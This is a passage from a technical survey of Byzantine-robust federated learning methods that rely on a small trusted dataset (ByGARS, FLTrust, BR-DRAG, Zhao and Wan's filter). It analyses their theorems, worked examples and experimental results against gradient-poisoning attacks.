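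The comparison with Zeno is unfair because Zeno needs $b$ to be at least the number of attackers, and every attack in the table uses more than three attackers. Molodtsov and colleagues show how much this matters in their second experiment. Five hospitals jointly trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in electrocardiograms, and the server used 100 recordings from a separate public dataset. The table gives the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

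| Method | No attack | Label flip, 3 of 5 | Random vectors, 3 of 5 | Inner-product manipulation, 4 of 5 | A Little Is Enough, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno, $b=2$ | 0.921 | 0.014 | 0.163 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| Zeno, $b=3$ | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| Zeno, $b=4$ | 0.860 | 0.735 | 0.824 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| BANT | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.947 |
| AutoBANT | 0.953 | 0.790 | 0.946 | 0.942 | 0.892 |
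| SimBANT | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.945 | 0.955 | 0.946 |

With $b=3$, Zeno does about as well as BANT in every column, but BANT doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers. With $b=4$, the server keeps only one hospital's gradient each round, and the result is worse even without an attack. Zeno's failure with $b=2$ in the last column is harder to explain, because only two hospitals were Byzantine and its theorem allows two for that setting.

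These experiments do not include a baseline trained only on the auxiliary data. A network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images would very probably score far below 85%, so the workers' data almost certainly helped in that test. The hospital test is less clear, because the detector only has to separate two classes and could score higher than one would expect after training on just the 100 auxiliary recordings.

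Choosing weights by direct minimisation makes AutoBANT more sensitive to the size of the trial dataset. On CIFAR-10, BANT and SimBANT remained stable with as few as 100 trial images, while AutoBANT failed at 100, was unstable up to 200, and worked from 250. More optimisation steps did not always help AutoBANT either. In one test, its accuracy rose from 56.5% with 15 steps per round to 83.3% with 60, then fell to 71.5% with 75. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, with nearly all the weight going to one worker.

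## Weighting workers by reputation or direction

BANT gives every worker a nonnegative weight. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) also allows negative weights. If a worker always flips the sign of its gradient, the server can multiply by a negative weight to recover an honest gradient. FLTrust and BR-DRAG set a worker's influence by the angle between its gradient and the baseline.

### How ByGARS learns reputations

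The server keeps a reputation weight $w_j$ for each worker and moves the model by $-\eta\sum_j w_jg_j$. All the weights start at zero. Ideally the server would choose the weights that make the auxiliary loss $\phi$ as low as possible after the step. ByGARS shares this aim with AutoBANT but puts no limits on the weights, which it improves gradually:

1. The server makes a trial update, $\hat\theta=\theta-\eta\sum_j w_jg_j$.
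2. It computes the gradient of the auxiliary loss at $\hat\theta$, using a batch of clean samples.
3. It corrects each weight, $w_j\leftarrow w_j+\beta\eta\,\langle g_j,\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)\rangle$, where $\beta$ is a second step size.
4. After a few repeats of these steps (three in most of the tests), it applies the corrected weights to the real model.

If moving further along $-g_j$ from the trial point would still lower the auxiliary loss, the inner product is positive and worker $j$ gains reputation.

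The repeated trials keep the workers waiting, so Regatti and colleagues also propose a cheaper version, ByGARS++, which has no trial update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_jw_jg_j,\qquad w_j\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,w_j+\beta\,\langle g_j,\bar g_0\rangle .$$

Each reputation is now a running average of the worker's inner products with the baseline, and this score stays fairly precise even in large models. The server can update the reputations while the workers compute their next gradients. Near the optimum, the inner products have random signs, so both step sizes shrink over time to keep this noise from erasing what the server learned earlier.

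### A flipped gradient put to use

The four workers from the distance filter's worked round show the effect. The population gradient is (4, 3) and the baseline is (3, 4). In the first round of ByGARS++ all reputations are zero, so the model does not move. If the workers use all their data each time, they send the same vectors in the second round. With $\beta=0.5$, the server then has:

| Worker | Vector sent | Inner product with baseline | Reputation | Contribution to the step |
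|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (3.8, 3.2) | 24.2 | 12.1 | (46.0, 38.7) |
| B, honest | (4.6, 2.6) | 24.2 | 12.1 | (55.7, 31.5) |
| C, Byzantine | (−4, −3) | −24.0 | −12.0 | (48.0, 36.0) |
| D, Byzantine | (1.8, 5.4) | 27.0 | 13.5 | (24.3, 72.9) |

Worker C's contribution points exactly along the population gradient. Dividing the sum of the contributions by the sum of the absolute reputations gives (3.50, 3.60), which is 0.78 from the population gradient. Setting C's weight to zero would raise the error to 1.03, and the baseline's error is 1.41. Worker D stays close to the baseline and gets the highest reputation, but it still does harm.

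That division is only for comparison. ByGARS++ doesn't normalise its weights, so the actual step here would be about 50 times as long as an ordinary one.

The server also weights each worker's vector by that worker's reputation from the previous round, so a worker with a good reputation could wreck the model in a single round by sending a huge vector. In their tests, Regatti and colleagues rescale every gradient to a fixed length, which limits this damage.

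### Tests with up to eight attackers of eight

Regatti and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 8 workers and 250 clean images. They compared their methods with the coordinate-wise median, plain averaging, and an ideal filter that always identifies the honest workers and averages their gradients with the baseline. A method that only discards bad gradients is unlikely to beat that filter by much.

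With 3 or 6 attackers, both versions of ByGARS withstood flipped signs, flipped labels, constant vectors and several other attacks, while the median failed once attackers were the majority. Both versions still learned in one test where seven of the eight workers attacked in five different ways.

When all eight workers flipped the signs of their gradients, both versions did about as well as with no attack, because they gave every worker a negative reputation, which reversed the flip and let them use all the workers' data. The ideal filter was left with only the clean images, so it was equivalent to auxiliary-only training and did clearly worse. This is good evidence that a reputation method can extract useful information from malicious workers, although a sign flip is the easiest attack for such a method to undo.

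"A Little Is Enough", an attack in which colluding workers add a small shared shift to their vectors, did much more damage. With three attackers, ByGARS was robust but ByGARS++ lost some accuracy on CIFAR-10. With four attackers among the eight workers, ByGARS lost some accuracy and ByGARS++ failed on both image datasets. Both methods withstood four attackers on a simulated regression with 20 parameters.

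High dimension helps explain the failure, because a shift at right angles to the baseline doesn't change a worker's inner product with it. In the running example, the population gradient has length 3. Suppose half the workers add the same shift of one standard deviation in every coordinate. The shift has length 14.6, no longer than an honest worker's noise. If it is at right angles to the population gradient, it typically changes a worker's inner product with the baseline by only about 2, while an honest worker's inner product averages 9, so the attackers keep good reputations. Honest noise mostly cancels in the average, but the shared shift moves the average by about 7.3, more than twice the length of the population gradient.

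ByGARS did better than ByGARS++ here, perhaps because it was close to plain averaging rather than because it detected the attackers. Regatti and colleagues found that ByGARS gave all the workers nearly equal reputations, and plain averaging also performed reasonably well against three such attackers.

### A theorem about one kind of attacker

The convergence theorem for ByGARS++ covers a much narrower range of attacks than the tests do. In the theorem, each worker computes an unbiased gradient and multiplies it by a random number with mean $\kappa_j$, whose distribution stays the same throughout training. An honest worker has $\kappa_j=1$, a worker that flips signs has a negative $\kappa_j$, and a worker that sends pure noise has $\kappa_j=0$. At least one $\kappa_j$ must be nonzero, but no worker has to be honest.

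If the population loss is strongly convex and the parameters and reputations stay bounded, ByGARS++ then converges to $\theta^*$ with probability 1. The step sizes must shrink at suitable rates, with the model's step size shrinking faster than the reputations'. The reputations can then keep up with the slowly moving model and settle near

$$w_j=\kappa_j\,\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2 .$$

With these weights the average step is $-\eta\,\bigl(\sum_j\kappa_j^2\bigr)\|\nabla F\|^2\,\nabla F$. Since $\kappa_j^2$ can't be negative, flipped gradients help as much as honest ones.

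The theorem gives no convergence rate, and this formula suggests convergence is very slow. The extra factor $\|\nabla F\|^2$ makes the steps shrink as the model approaches the optimum. With step sizes proportional to $1/t$, as in the tests, the distance to $\theta^*$ shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log t}$, so squaring the number of rounds reduces it by a factor of 1.4. The tests also ran far from the regime the theorem describes. On the CIFAR-10 schedule for ByGARS++, the model's step size stays larger than the reputations' until $t$ reaches about 30 trillion.

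A real attacker's gradients need not follow a fixed distribution. A worker could behave honestly until its reputation has settled and then flip the sign of its gradients. If the inner products keep the same size and $\beta$ stays at its starting value of 0.001, the reputation takes about 700 rounds to turn negative, and in each of those rounds the worker pushes the model toward higher loss. If $\beta$ shrinks during training, the delay is longer. ByGARS++ lacks the current-round check that BANT uses against this attack.

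### Convergence to the optimum and the $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ rate

In their review of earlier methods, Zhao and Wan state that the reputation-score approach has an error of order $\sqrt{d/N_A}$. This seems to contradict a theorem that guarantees convergence to $\theta^*$ itself.

The two statements assume different supplies of clean data. The theorem requires the baseline gradient to equal the population gradient on average in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. This holds if the server draws new clean samples from the true distribution each round. Over infinitely many rounds, it would then use infinitely many clean samples, and $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ would also be zero. A server with 250 images has to reuse them. Gradients computed on random batches of those images are unbiased estimates of the gradient of the auxiliary loss, whose minimum is at $\theta_A$ rather than $\theta^*$.

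A simple example, which comes from neither paper, shows what reuse does. Let the population loss be $\frac12\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ and the auxiliary loss $\frac12\|\theta-\theta_A\|^2$. Both have the same curvature in every direction, as happens when the task is to estimate a mean. The workers send exact multiples $\kappa_j(\theta-\theta^*)$ of the population gradient, the server uses its whole clean dataset, and the reputations keep up with the model. They settle at

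$$w_j=\kappa_j\,\langle\theta-\theta^*,\,\theta-\theta_A\rangle .$$

The inner product is positive where the angle at $\theta$ between the lines to $\theta^*$ and $\theta_A$ is less than 90 degrees, and negative where it is greater. By Thales' theorem, the boundary is the sphere that has the segment from $\theta^*$ to $\theta_A$ as its diameter. Outside the sphere, honest workers have positive reputations and the model moves straight towards $\theta^*$. Inside it, every reputation has the wrong sign, so the server reverses honest gradients and the model moves away from $\theta^*$. On the sphere, all reputations are zero and the model stops.

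With two parameters, $\theta^*=(0,0)$ and $\theta_A=(2,0)$, small steps lead to these end points:

| Start | Model stops at | Distance from $\theta^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (4, 4) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| (−4, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |

From the first start, training ends exactly at the auxiliary-only solution, even if every worker is honest. If the angle at $\theta^*$ between the start and $\theta_A$ is $\omega < 90^\circ$, the model stops at a distance of $\|\theta_A-\theta^*\|\cos\omega$ from $\theta^*$. In the worst case, this distance is the whole diameter, whose typical length is $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ when the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate. Zhao and Wan's rate is therefore right for the worst start.

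For most starts in this example, the diameter overstates how far from $\theta^*$ the model stops. In many dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to $\theta_A$, with $|\cos\omega|$ about $1/\sqrt d$. In the running example, the diameter is 22.6, but the model would typically stop within about 0.14 of $\theta^*$. It is unclear how much of this advantage remains in real training, where uneven curvature bends the path and attackers can push the model sideways.

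### FLTrust: weights from direction alone

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, take the opposite view of negative scores and set them to zero. The server trains on its own clean data in each round, just as a worker does, and compares directions. With one local training step per round, the rule is as follows:

1. The server computes the cosine of the angle between each $g_j$ and the baseline. The worker's trust score is $s_j=\max\{0,\cos(g_j,\bar g_0)\}$.
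2. It rescales each $g_j$ to the length of the baseline, $\tilde g_j=\frac{\|\bar g_0\|}{\|g_j\|}\,g_j$.
3. It moves the model along the weighted average

$$G=\frac{\sum_js_j\,\tilde g_j}{\sum_js_j}.$$

Rescaling stops an attacker from dominating the average with a long vector. It also lengthens short vectors, which Cao and colleagues think are more likely to be honest. The server leaves its own gradient out of the average. The method does not use reputations, so a worker's past behaviour does not affect its weight.

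In the four-worker example, the trust scores are 0.97, 0.92, 0 and 0.95. The average is (3.25, 3.48), with an error of 0.90. ByGARS++, which also used the flipped gradient, had a slightly lower error of 0.78, and the baseline had a higher error of 1.41.

FLTrust can stall in the same place as ByGARS++. Inside the ball in the quadratic example, honest workers have a negative cosine and so get a score of zero, while workers that flip their signs get a positive score. If all the workers are honest, every score is zero and the formula for $G$ is undefined.

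### The FLTrust theorem

The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and one local step, and allows any number of attackers. In the notation used for the distance filter, it states that with high probability

$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|\le(1-\rho)^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|+\frac{12\,\eta\,\Delta_1}{\rho},$$

$$\rho=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{c^2}{4M^2}}-24\,\eta\,\Delta_2-2\,\eta M .$$

Here $\Delta_1$ is the same quantity as in Cao and Lai's theorem and is of order $\sqrt{d/N_A}$. The error floor therefore has the same form as in that theorem and does not improve when workers are honest.

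The theorem gives a guarantee only if $\rho$ is positive, and no valid step size makes it positive. The square root is the factor by which an exact gradient step of size $c/(2M^2)$ shrinks the distance. At that step size, $2\eta M$ equals $c/M$, and the two terms always add up to more than 1; in the easiest case, $c=M$, their sum is 1.87. Changing the step size does not help, because an exact step of size $\eta$ reduces the distance in the flattest direction by at most a fraction $\eta c$, while the last term adds back a fraction $2\eta M$.

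The trouble starts in the proof's first lemma, which allows too large an error:

$$\|G-\nabla F\|\le3\,\|\bar g_0-\nabla F\|+2\,\|\nabla F\| .$$

This bound would hold even for a server that stepped in exactly the wrong direction, with $G=-\nabla F$, because the lemma uses only the length of $G$ and ignores the trust scores. Using the scores would help a little, since every accepted vector lies within 90 degrees of the baseline, so its distance from the baseline is at most $\sqrt2\,\|\bar g_0\|$. But the proofs for the distance filter need a factor below 1 in place of $\sqrt2$. FLTrust's theorem therefore gives an error floor of the expected order but does not establish that the method reaches it.

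An attacker can exploit this gap when the clean dataset is small. In the running example, suppose the population gradient has length 10, less than half the baseline's error. Honest gradients have a cosine of only about 0.23 with the baseline, because both vectors are mostly noise. An attacker who knows both the population gradient and the baseline can send a vector at 60 degrees to the baseline, on the side facing away from the population gradient, and score 0.5. Each attacker therefore gets more than twice the weight of an honest worker. If more than about 31% of workers do this, the server's average step points uphill. The attack is far weaker when the population gradient is much longer than the baseline's noise, because honest workers then score well.

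### FLTrust's results

For the tests below, Cao and colleagues used 100 clean images and 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. The workers held different mixes of classes. The table gives test errors in per cent. The Trim attack is designed to defeat the trimmed mean and the median, and the adaptive attack to defeat FLTrust.

| Dataset and attack | Plain averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
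|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| MNIST, Trim | 28 | 10 | 23 | 43 | 6 |
| MNIST, adaptive | 13 | 10 | 22 | 90 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 16 | 54 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, Trim | 81 | 51 | 72 | 75 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive | 90 | 58 | 69 | 82 | 20 |

These were strong results for 2020, since Krum and the trimmed mean were given the exact number of attackers. FLTrust also kept the success rate of a backdoor attack, which makes the model misclassify inputs that contain a chosen pattern, to 3% or less on all six datasets. Training on the 100 clean MNIST images alone gave an error of 21%, against 5% for FLTrust, so the workers' data helped.

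Each part of the rule mattered on MNIST. Without clipping at zero, the error rose to 28% with no attack and to about 90% under every attack. Without rescaling, the backdoor attack raised it to 94%. Including the server's own gradient in the average with a score of 1 gave an error of 7% without an attack but 94% under the adaptive attack. The small clean dataset, which Cao and colleagues blame, does not fully explain this result, because training on that dataset alone gave an error of only 21%.

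FLTrust withstood the standard attacks on MNIST with up to 90% of workers malicious. Under the adaptive attack, it stayed accurate with up to roughly 40% to 60% malicious, depending on the dataset. The adaptive attack was probably far from the strongest possible one. It starts from the Trim attack's vectors and improves each with 100 updates along one random direction at a time, in a network with more than 100,000 parameters, so it searches very little of the space. The FLTrust paper acknowledges that stronger attacks may exist.

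### BR-DRAG: bending gradients towards the baseline

FLTrust discards any gradient more than 90 degrees from the baseline, which can remove honest workers whose data are unusual. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, keep every gradient and turn it towards the baseline instead. Their method, BR-DRAG, first rescales each gradient to the baseline's length, as FLTrust does, and then replaces it with

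$$v_j=(1-\lambda_j)\,\tilde g_j+\lambda_j\,\bar g_0,\qquad\lambda_j=\gamma\,\bigl(1-\cos(g_j,\bar g_0)\bigr).$$

The server takes a plain average of the $v_j$. The parameter $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and Xiao and colleagues used 1/2 in their tests. At that value, a gradient that points in the same direction as the baseline stays unchanged, one at right angles becomes an even mix of itself and the baseline, and one in exactly the opposite direction becomes the baseline.

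In the four-worker example, BR-DRAG turns the flipped vector (−4, −3) into (2.86, 3.86), almost a copy of the baseline (3, 4). ByGARS++ extracts useful information about the population gradient from the same vector. BR-DRAG's average has an error of 1.03, compared with 0.90 for FLTrust.

Bending makes the method very hard to break. At $\gamma=1/2$, the distance between a corrected vector and the baseline is

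$$\|v_j-\bar g_0\|=\frac{1+x}{2}\sqrt{2(1-x)}\;\|\bar g_0\|,\qquad x=\cos(g_j,\bar g_0).$$

This is largest at $x=1/3$, where it equals $\sqrt{16/27}\,\|\bar g_0\|$, or about 0.77 times the baseline's length. The average therefore lies in the acceptance ball of a distance filter with $\xi=0.77$, whatever the workers send.

The earlier proof about that ball then also applies to BR-DRAG if each machine takes one local step per round. Under that proof's conditions, which include a fixed clean dataset, training converges to the auxiliary-only solution $\theta_A$, and the final error is again of order $\sqrt{d/N_A}$. The guaranteed convergence speed is 41% of the speed without workers.

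### What BR-DRAG's theorem covers

Xiao and colleagues prove a bound for losses that need not be convex and for workers with different data. Over $T$ rounds, the average squared length of the gradient of the workers' overall loss is at most a term proportional to $1/(\eta T)$ plus a constant $W$. They say the result holds for any proportion of attackers, with the same convergence rate as training without attacks.

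Like the ByGARS++ theorem, the bound does not include $N_A$, the size of the clean dataset, because its proof assumes that the server's gradients are unbiased for the workers' overall loss. In the paper's tests, however, accuracy fell as the clean dataset shrank.

The theorem also restricts $\gamma$ in ways that depend on the attackers. Let $p$ be the share of attackers in a round and $\bar x$ their average cosine with the baseline. In the first case the server sets $\gamma=1/(1-\bar x)$, so it must know what the attackers are sending. If they all have the same cosine, this choice makes $\lambda_j=1$ and replaces every malicious vector with the baseline. The proof adds up the attackers' coefficients as if all their vectors pointed the same way, so it does not cover attackers whose vectors point in different directions.

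The second case allows other values of $\gamma$ but imposes a further condition. For attackers with an average cosine of zero and $\gamma=1/2$, this condition reduces to

$$9p\le1+\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is now the sum of the honest workers' cosines, each multiplied by the ratio of the baseline's length to that of the worker's gradient, divided by the number of workers in the round. If honest gradients match the baseline perfectly in both length and direction, $\rho=1-p$ and the condition holds only up to about 18% attackers. One of the attacks in the tests multiplies gradients by random numbers of either sign, which gives an average cosine near zero, and the tests used 30% and 60% attackers. In this second case $W$ also has a part that does not shrink with the step size, so the claimed rate does not follow.

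### BR-DRAG and FLTrust compared

Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG and FLTrust with 40 workers, ten per round, and 3,000 clean samples. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of workers flipping signs, BR-DRAG's accuracy was 13.4 points higher than FLTrust's at one level of difference between the workers' data and 9.8 points higher at the other. With 60% attackers, BR-DRAG still converged, while methods based on the geometric median got much worse. Under two attacks designed to evade distance checks, FLTrust did better than plain averaging but worse than BR-DRAG.

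The comparison may be unfair to FLTrust. The original rule keeps the direction of each worker's update and replaces its length with the baseline's, but the formula that Xiao and colleagues give for FLTrust does the opposite. If their code follows this formula, they tested a different method. They also swapped FLTrust's trust scores into BR-DRAG and found that accuracy fell, but this version does not divide by the sum of the scores. If 70% of workers are honest with a cosine of 0.2 and the rest score zero, the missing division makes each step about seven times shorter than in FLTrust, which would slow training even if the directions were good.

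The clean dataset was also 30 times the size of FLTrust's default of 100 images. The average CIFAR-10 worker held about 1,250 images, less than half as many as the server. The tests don't include a run trained on the auxiliary data alone. A method whose average never differs from the baseline by more than 0.77 times the baseline's length should keep learning with 60% attackers even if the honest workers contribute nothing, so this result alone doesn't show that their data helped.

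BR-DRAG also gives the server more work. On hardware equal to a worker's, computing the baseline and the corrections took 139% of a worker's training time per round on CIFAR-10 and 153% on CIFAR-100.

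## Using the clean samples only in the directions where workers disagree

The methods described so far use the baseline gradient to judge each worker's whole vector, so their guarantees include the baseline's error in all $d$ directions. Zhao and Wan use the clean samples only in the few directions where the workers disagree most, and average the workers' gradients in all the others.

### A short list of candidate gradients

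Their method estimates a mean in the semi-verified model, treating the workers' gradients as the untrusted points. *Learning from Untrusted Data* solved this problem indirectly, by first running a list-decodable estimator on the untrusted points to produce a short list of candidate means, at least one of which is close to the true mean. It then used the verified samples to pick one candidate.

Attackers can bias the answer only slightly if their vectors resemble the honest ones. If their vectors are very different, they form separate clusters, and the estimator can return each cluster as its own candidate. The list can be short because only about $1/\alpha$ clusters can be as large as the honest one. If no direction has variance above $\sigma^2$, the best candidate is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, up to logarithmic factors. Each worker's gradient averages $n$ samples, so the error for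 gradients becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, which would be 0.17 in the running example if there were enough workers.

Picking a candidate from the list takes few clean samples. To compare two candidates, the server projects the baseline gradient onto the line through them and checks which candidate is closer. As with an inner-product score, only the baseline's error along that line matters, and its standard error is 0.14 with 50 clean images. If two candidates are 3 apart, the midpoint is more than ten standard errors from either one. The number of clean samples needed to pick from $L$ candidates is proportional to $\log L$.

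The reduction also works in reverse. If $k$ verified samples are enough to solve a problem, a learner with no verified samples can draw about $(1/\alpha)^k$ random groups of $k$ untrusted samples and solve the problem once per group, treating that group as verified. At least one group is likely to contain only honest samples, so the resulting list of answers probably contains a good one.

*LiD-FL* (Liu et al., 2025) applies the list idea to federated learning without clean data. The server keeps a list of models instead of one, and Liu and colleagues prove convergence for strongly convex, smooth losses with no strict limit on the share of attackers. But the list only guarantees that one of its models is good, so choosing that model still takes outside information.

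### The direct method

Zhao and Wan argue that building a list first is complicated and uses more clean samples than necessary. Their server instead processes the workers' vectors $g_1,\dots,g_m$ as follows:

1. It discards every vector longer than $m^{1/3}$ and calls the remaining set $S$.
2. It computes the mean $\mu(S)$ and the covariance matrix
$$V(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}(g_i-\mu(S))(g_i-\mu(S))^T .$$
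The eigenvectors $u_1,u_2,\dots$ of this matrix are directions at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the vectors along $u_k$. The server sorts them from largest to smallest.
3. If the $p$-th eigenvalue is at least a threshold $\lambda_c$, it gives each vector the score
$$\tau_i=\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{\langle u_k,\,g_i-\mu(S)\rangle^2}{\lambda_k},$$
removes it with probability $\tau_i/\tau_{\max}$, and goes back to step 2.
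4. Otherwise it outputs
$$G=P\,\bar g_0+(I-P)\,\mu(S),\qquad P=\sum_{k=1}^{p}u_ku_k^T .$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the top $p$ directions, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. The final estimate therefore takes $p$ components from the clean samples and $d-p$ from the workers.

Zhao and Wan include step 1 to simplify the proof and consider it unnecessary in practice. In the running example, it would make the server discard every honest worker, because the limit is $500^{1/3}\approx7.9$ and noise alone makes an honest gradient about 14.6 long. The proof does not account for honest vectors lost at this step. The calculations below omit step 1.

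### Five workers in three dimensions

Suppose the population gradient is (4, 3, 2) and the baseline gradient is (3, 4, 1), a Euclidean error of 1.73. Three of the five workers are Byzantine and collude to push the first coordinate in the wrong direction.

| Worker | Vector sent |
|---|---|
| A, honest | (4.2, 3.1, 1.9) |
| B, honest | (3.8, 2.9, 2.1) |
| C, Byzantine | (−6, 3.2, 2.0) |
| D, Byzantine | (−6, 2.9, 2.2) |
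| E, Byzantine | (−6, 2.9, 1.8) |

The average of the five vectors is (−2, 3, 2), which has an error of 6. Their variance is about 24 along the first axis and at most 0.02 along the other two, so the first eigenvector points almost exactly along the first axis. With $p=1$ and $\lambda_c=30$, the server removes no workers. It takes the first coordinate from the baseline and the other two from the workers' average, which gives (3, 3, 2). The error is 1.00, lower than that of the baseline or the workers' average.

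With $\lambda_c=20$, the server would start removing vectors, mostly honest ones. The three attackers pull the average towards themselves, so the honest vectors lie farther from it. Worker A scores 1.60, B scores 1.40 and each attacker scores 0.67. The server would remove A with certainty, B with probability 0.88 and each attacker with probability 0.42. The filter is safe only when $p$ is large compared with $1/\alpha$.

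### Why $p$ has to exceed $8/\alpha$

Dividing by the eigenvalues in the score gives every one of the $p$ directions variance 1, so the average score over $S$ is exactly $p$. The proof compares this with the average score of honest vectors. It starts from a well-behaved group of $\alpha m/2$ honest workers whose spread around the population gradient is at most $B$ in every direction. If $H$ is the set of those still in $S$, the proof bounds their average score by

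$$\frac{B}{\lambda_p}\,p+\frac{|S|}{|H|}.$$

The first term is the spread of the honest vectors. The second is the distance between their average and the average of all the vectors, which attackers can increase. A threshold of at least $4B$ keeps the first term below $p/4$. The ratio $|S|/|H|$ starts at $2/\alpha$, so $p\ge8/\alpha$ keeps the second term below $p/4$ too. Honest vectors then score at most half as much as vectors in general, and the server removes them at no more than about half the overall rate.

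It follows that $|H|/\sqrt{|S|}$ does not fall, apart from chance fluctuations. When the loop ends, at least an $\alpha/2$ fraction of the remaining vectors are honest. The filter can still discard many honest workers. In the running example, the guarantee holds even if the filter keeps only about 11 of the 150.

The proof has a gap here. If the server removes the honest vectors nearest the population gradient, the ones it keeps may be more spread out than the original group, so the first term needs an extra factor of up to $2/\alpha$. Zhao and Wan include this factor in a later step but omit it in this one. Raising the threshold in proportion to $\sqrt{m/|S|}$ as the server removes vectors closes the gap without changing the final error bound, but both versions of the paper keep the threshold fixed.

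### Where the factor $d$ goes

The part of the error that comes from the clean samples now covers only $p$ directions. If $P$ does not depend on those samples,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|P(\bar g_0-\nabla F)\|^2=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma)}{N_A}\le\frac{\sigma^2p}{N_A}.$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, the smallest permitted $p$ is 27, and this part is at most 0.54 in the running example, compared with 509 for the whole baseline. $P$ must be independent of the clean samples, so the server uses them only in step 4, and the theorem assumes that attackers do not know them.

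In the other $d-p$ directions, the threshold limits the attackers. Suppose a fraction $b$ of the vectors in $S$ comes from attackers, who are on average shifted by $s$ from the honest vectors in some direction. The variance in that direction is then at least $b(1-b)s^2$. If the direction is not among the top $p$, this variance must be below $\lambda_c$, so the attackers move the average by less than

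$$bs<\sqrt{\frac{b}{1-b}\,\lambda_c}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_c}{\alpha}} .$$

Attackers can make larger changes in the top $p$ directions, but the server ignores the workers' average there.

Adding the errors of the surviving honest vectors gives Zhao and Wan's Theorem 1. If

$$p>\frac8\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda_c>\frac{32\,\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{2d}{\alpha m}\right),$$

then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|G-\nabla F\|^2\le\frac{3\sigma^2p}{N_A}+\frac{15\,\lambda_c}{2\alpha}+\delta_m ,$$

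where $\delta_m$ shrinks faster than any power of $m$.

### Two models of contamination

Theorem 1 covers additive contamination, in which attackers choose which workers to take over without regard to the workers' data. The attackers can replace up to $(1-\alpha)m$ gradients with arbitrary vectors, but the remaining gradients are a fair sample of honest ones.

Under strong contamination, attackers inspect all the honest gradients first and then choose which to replace. They could, for instance, replace every gradient except the 30% that point furthest in one direction. Even a server that knew which gradients were genuine would then get a biased average. Zhao and Wan expect practice to fall between the two models, since attackers rarely choose workers at random but also rarely see every gradient. Their Theorem 2 gives the same error bound for strong contamination with a higher threshold:

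$$\lambda_c>\frac{8\sigma^2}{\alpha n}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{16\,d\ln^2m}{3\alpha m}}\right)^2 .$$

If there are at least about $d/\alpha$ workers (more by a factor of $\ln^2m$ under strong contamination) and $p$ is of order $1/\alpha$, the bounds on the gradient error simplify to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\alpha N_A}}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\alpha N_A}}+\frac{\sigma}{\alpha\sqrt n},$$

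up to constants, for additive and strong contamination respectively. Neither contains the factor $\sqrt d$ in the error of auxiliary-only training.

Zhao and Wan list two advantages over the indirect method. First, the bound holds even with a single clean sample, while picking from a list takes about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ clean samples. Second, the method does not require knowing $\alpha$ exactly, because a wide range of $p$ gives the same rate when clean data are plentiful. The second advantage requires many workers, since otherwise the permitted threshold also depends on $\alpha$.

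### The number of workers must grow with the model

Substituting the smallest permitted threshold into Theorem 1 shows that $d$ has not disappeared. Apart from $\delta_m$, the bound for additive contamination is

$$\frac{3\sigma^2p}{N_A}+\frac{240\,\sigma^2}{\alpha n}+\frac{480\,\sigma^2d}{\alpha^2mn}.$$

In the running example, the three terms are 1.6, 6.7 and 2,262, so the theorem bounds the squared error by about 2,270. Training on the auxiliary data alone gives a squared error of 509. The corresponding distances are 47.6 and 22.6.

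The third term is $480/\alpha$ times the squared error of averaging all the honest gradients, or 1,600 times at $\alpha=0.3$. It is smaller than $\sigma^2d/N_A$ only if the workers together hold more than $480/\alpha^2$ times as many samples as the server, whatever the size of the model. At $\alpha=0.3$ that is about 5,300 times as many, but in the MNIST example they hold only 1,200 times as many. Splitting the same images among more workers would not help, because the term depends on the total number of samples, $mn$.

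The table shows how the bounds improve if each new worker brings 120 images of its own and 30% of workers are always honest. All figures are scaled so that auxiliary-only training has an error of 22.6.

| Workers | Bound, additive contamination | Bound, strong contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.6 | 443 |
| 2,260 | 22.6 | 260 |
| 84,800 ($d/\alpha$) | 4.6 | 64 |
| 1.2 million | 3.0 | 22.6 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 2.7 |

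The bound improves on auxiliary-only training above about 2,260 workers under additive contamination and above about 1.2 million under strong contamination. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that they have no good bound when $d$ is much larger than $m$, and note that the best methods for an honest majority have the same problem.

The difficulty is that there are far fewer vectors than dimensions. Honest noise has a variance of $1/120$ in each direction, but 150 random vectors in 25,450 dimensions are almost orthogonal, so the sample variance along each vector is much larger. The largest sample variance among the honest vectors is about 1.6, roughly 200 times the true value, and the threshold must allow for this.

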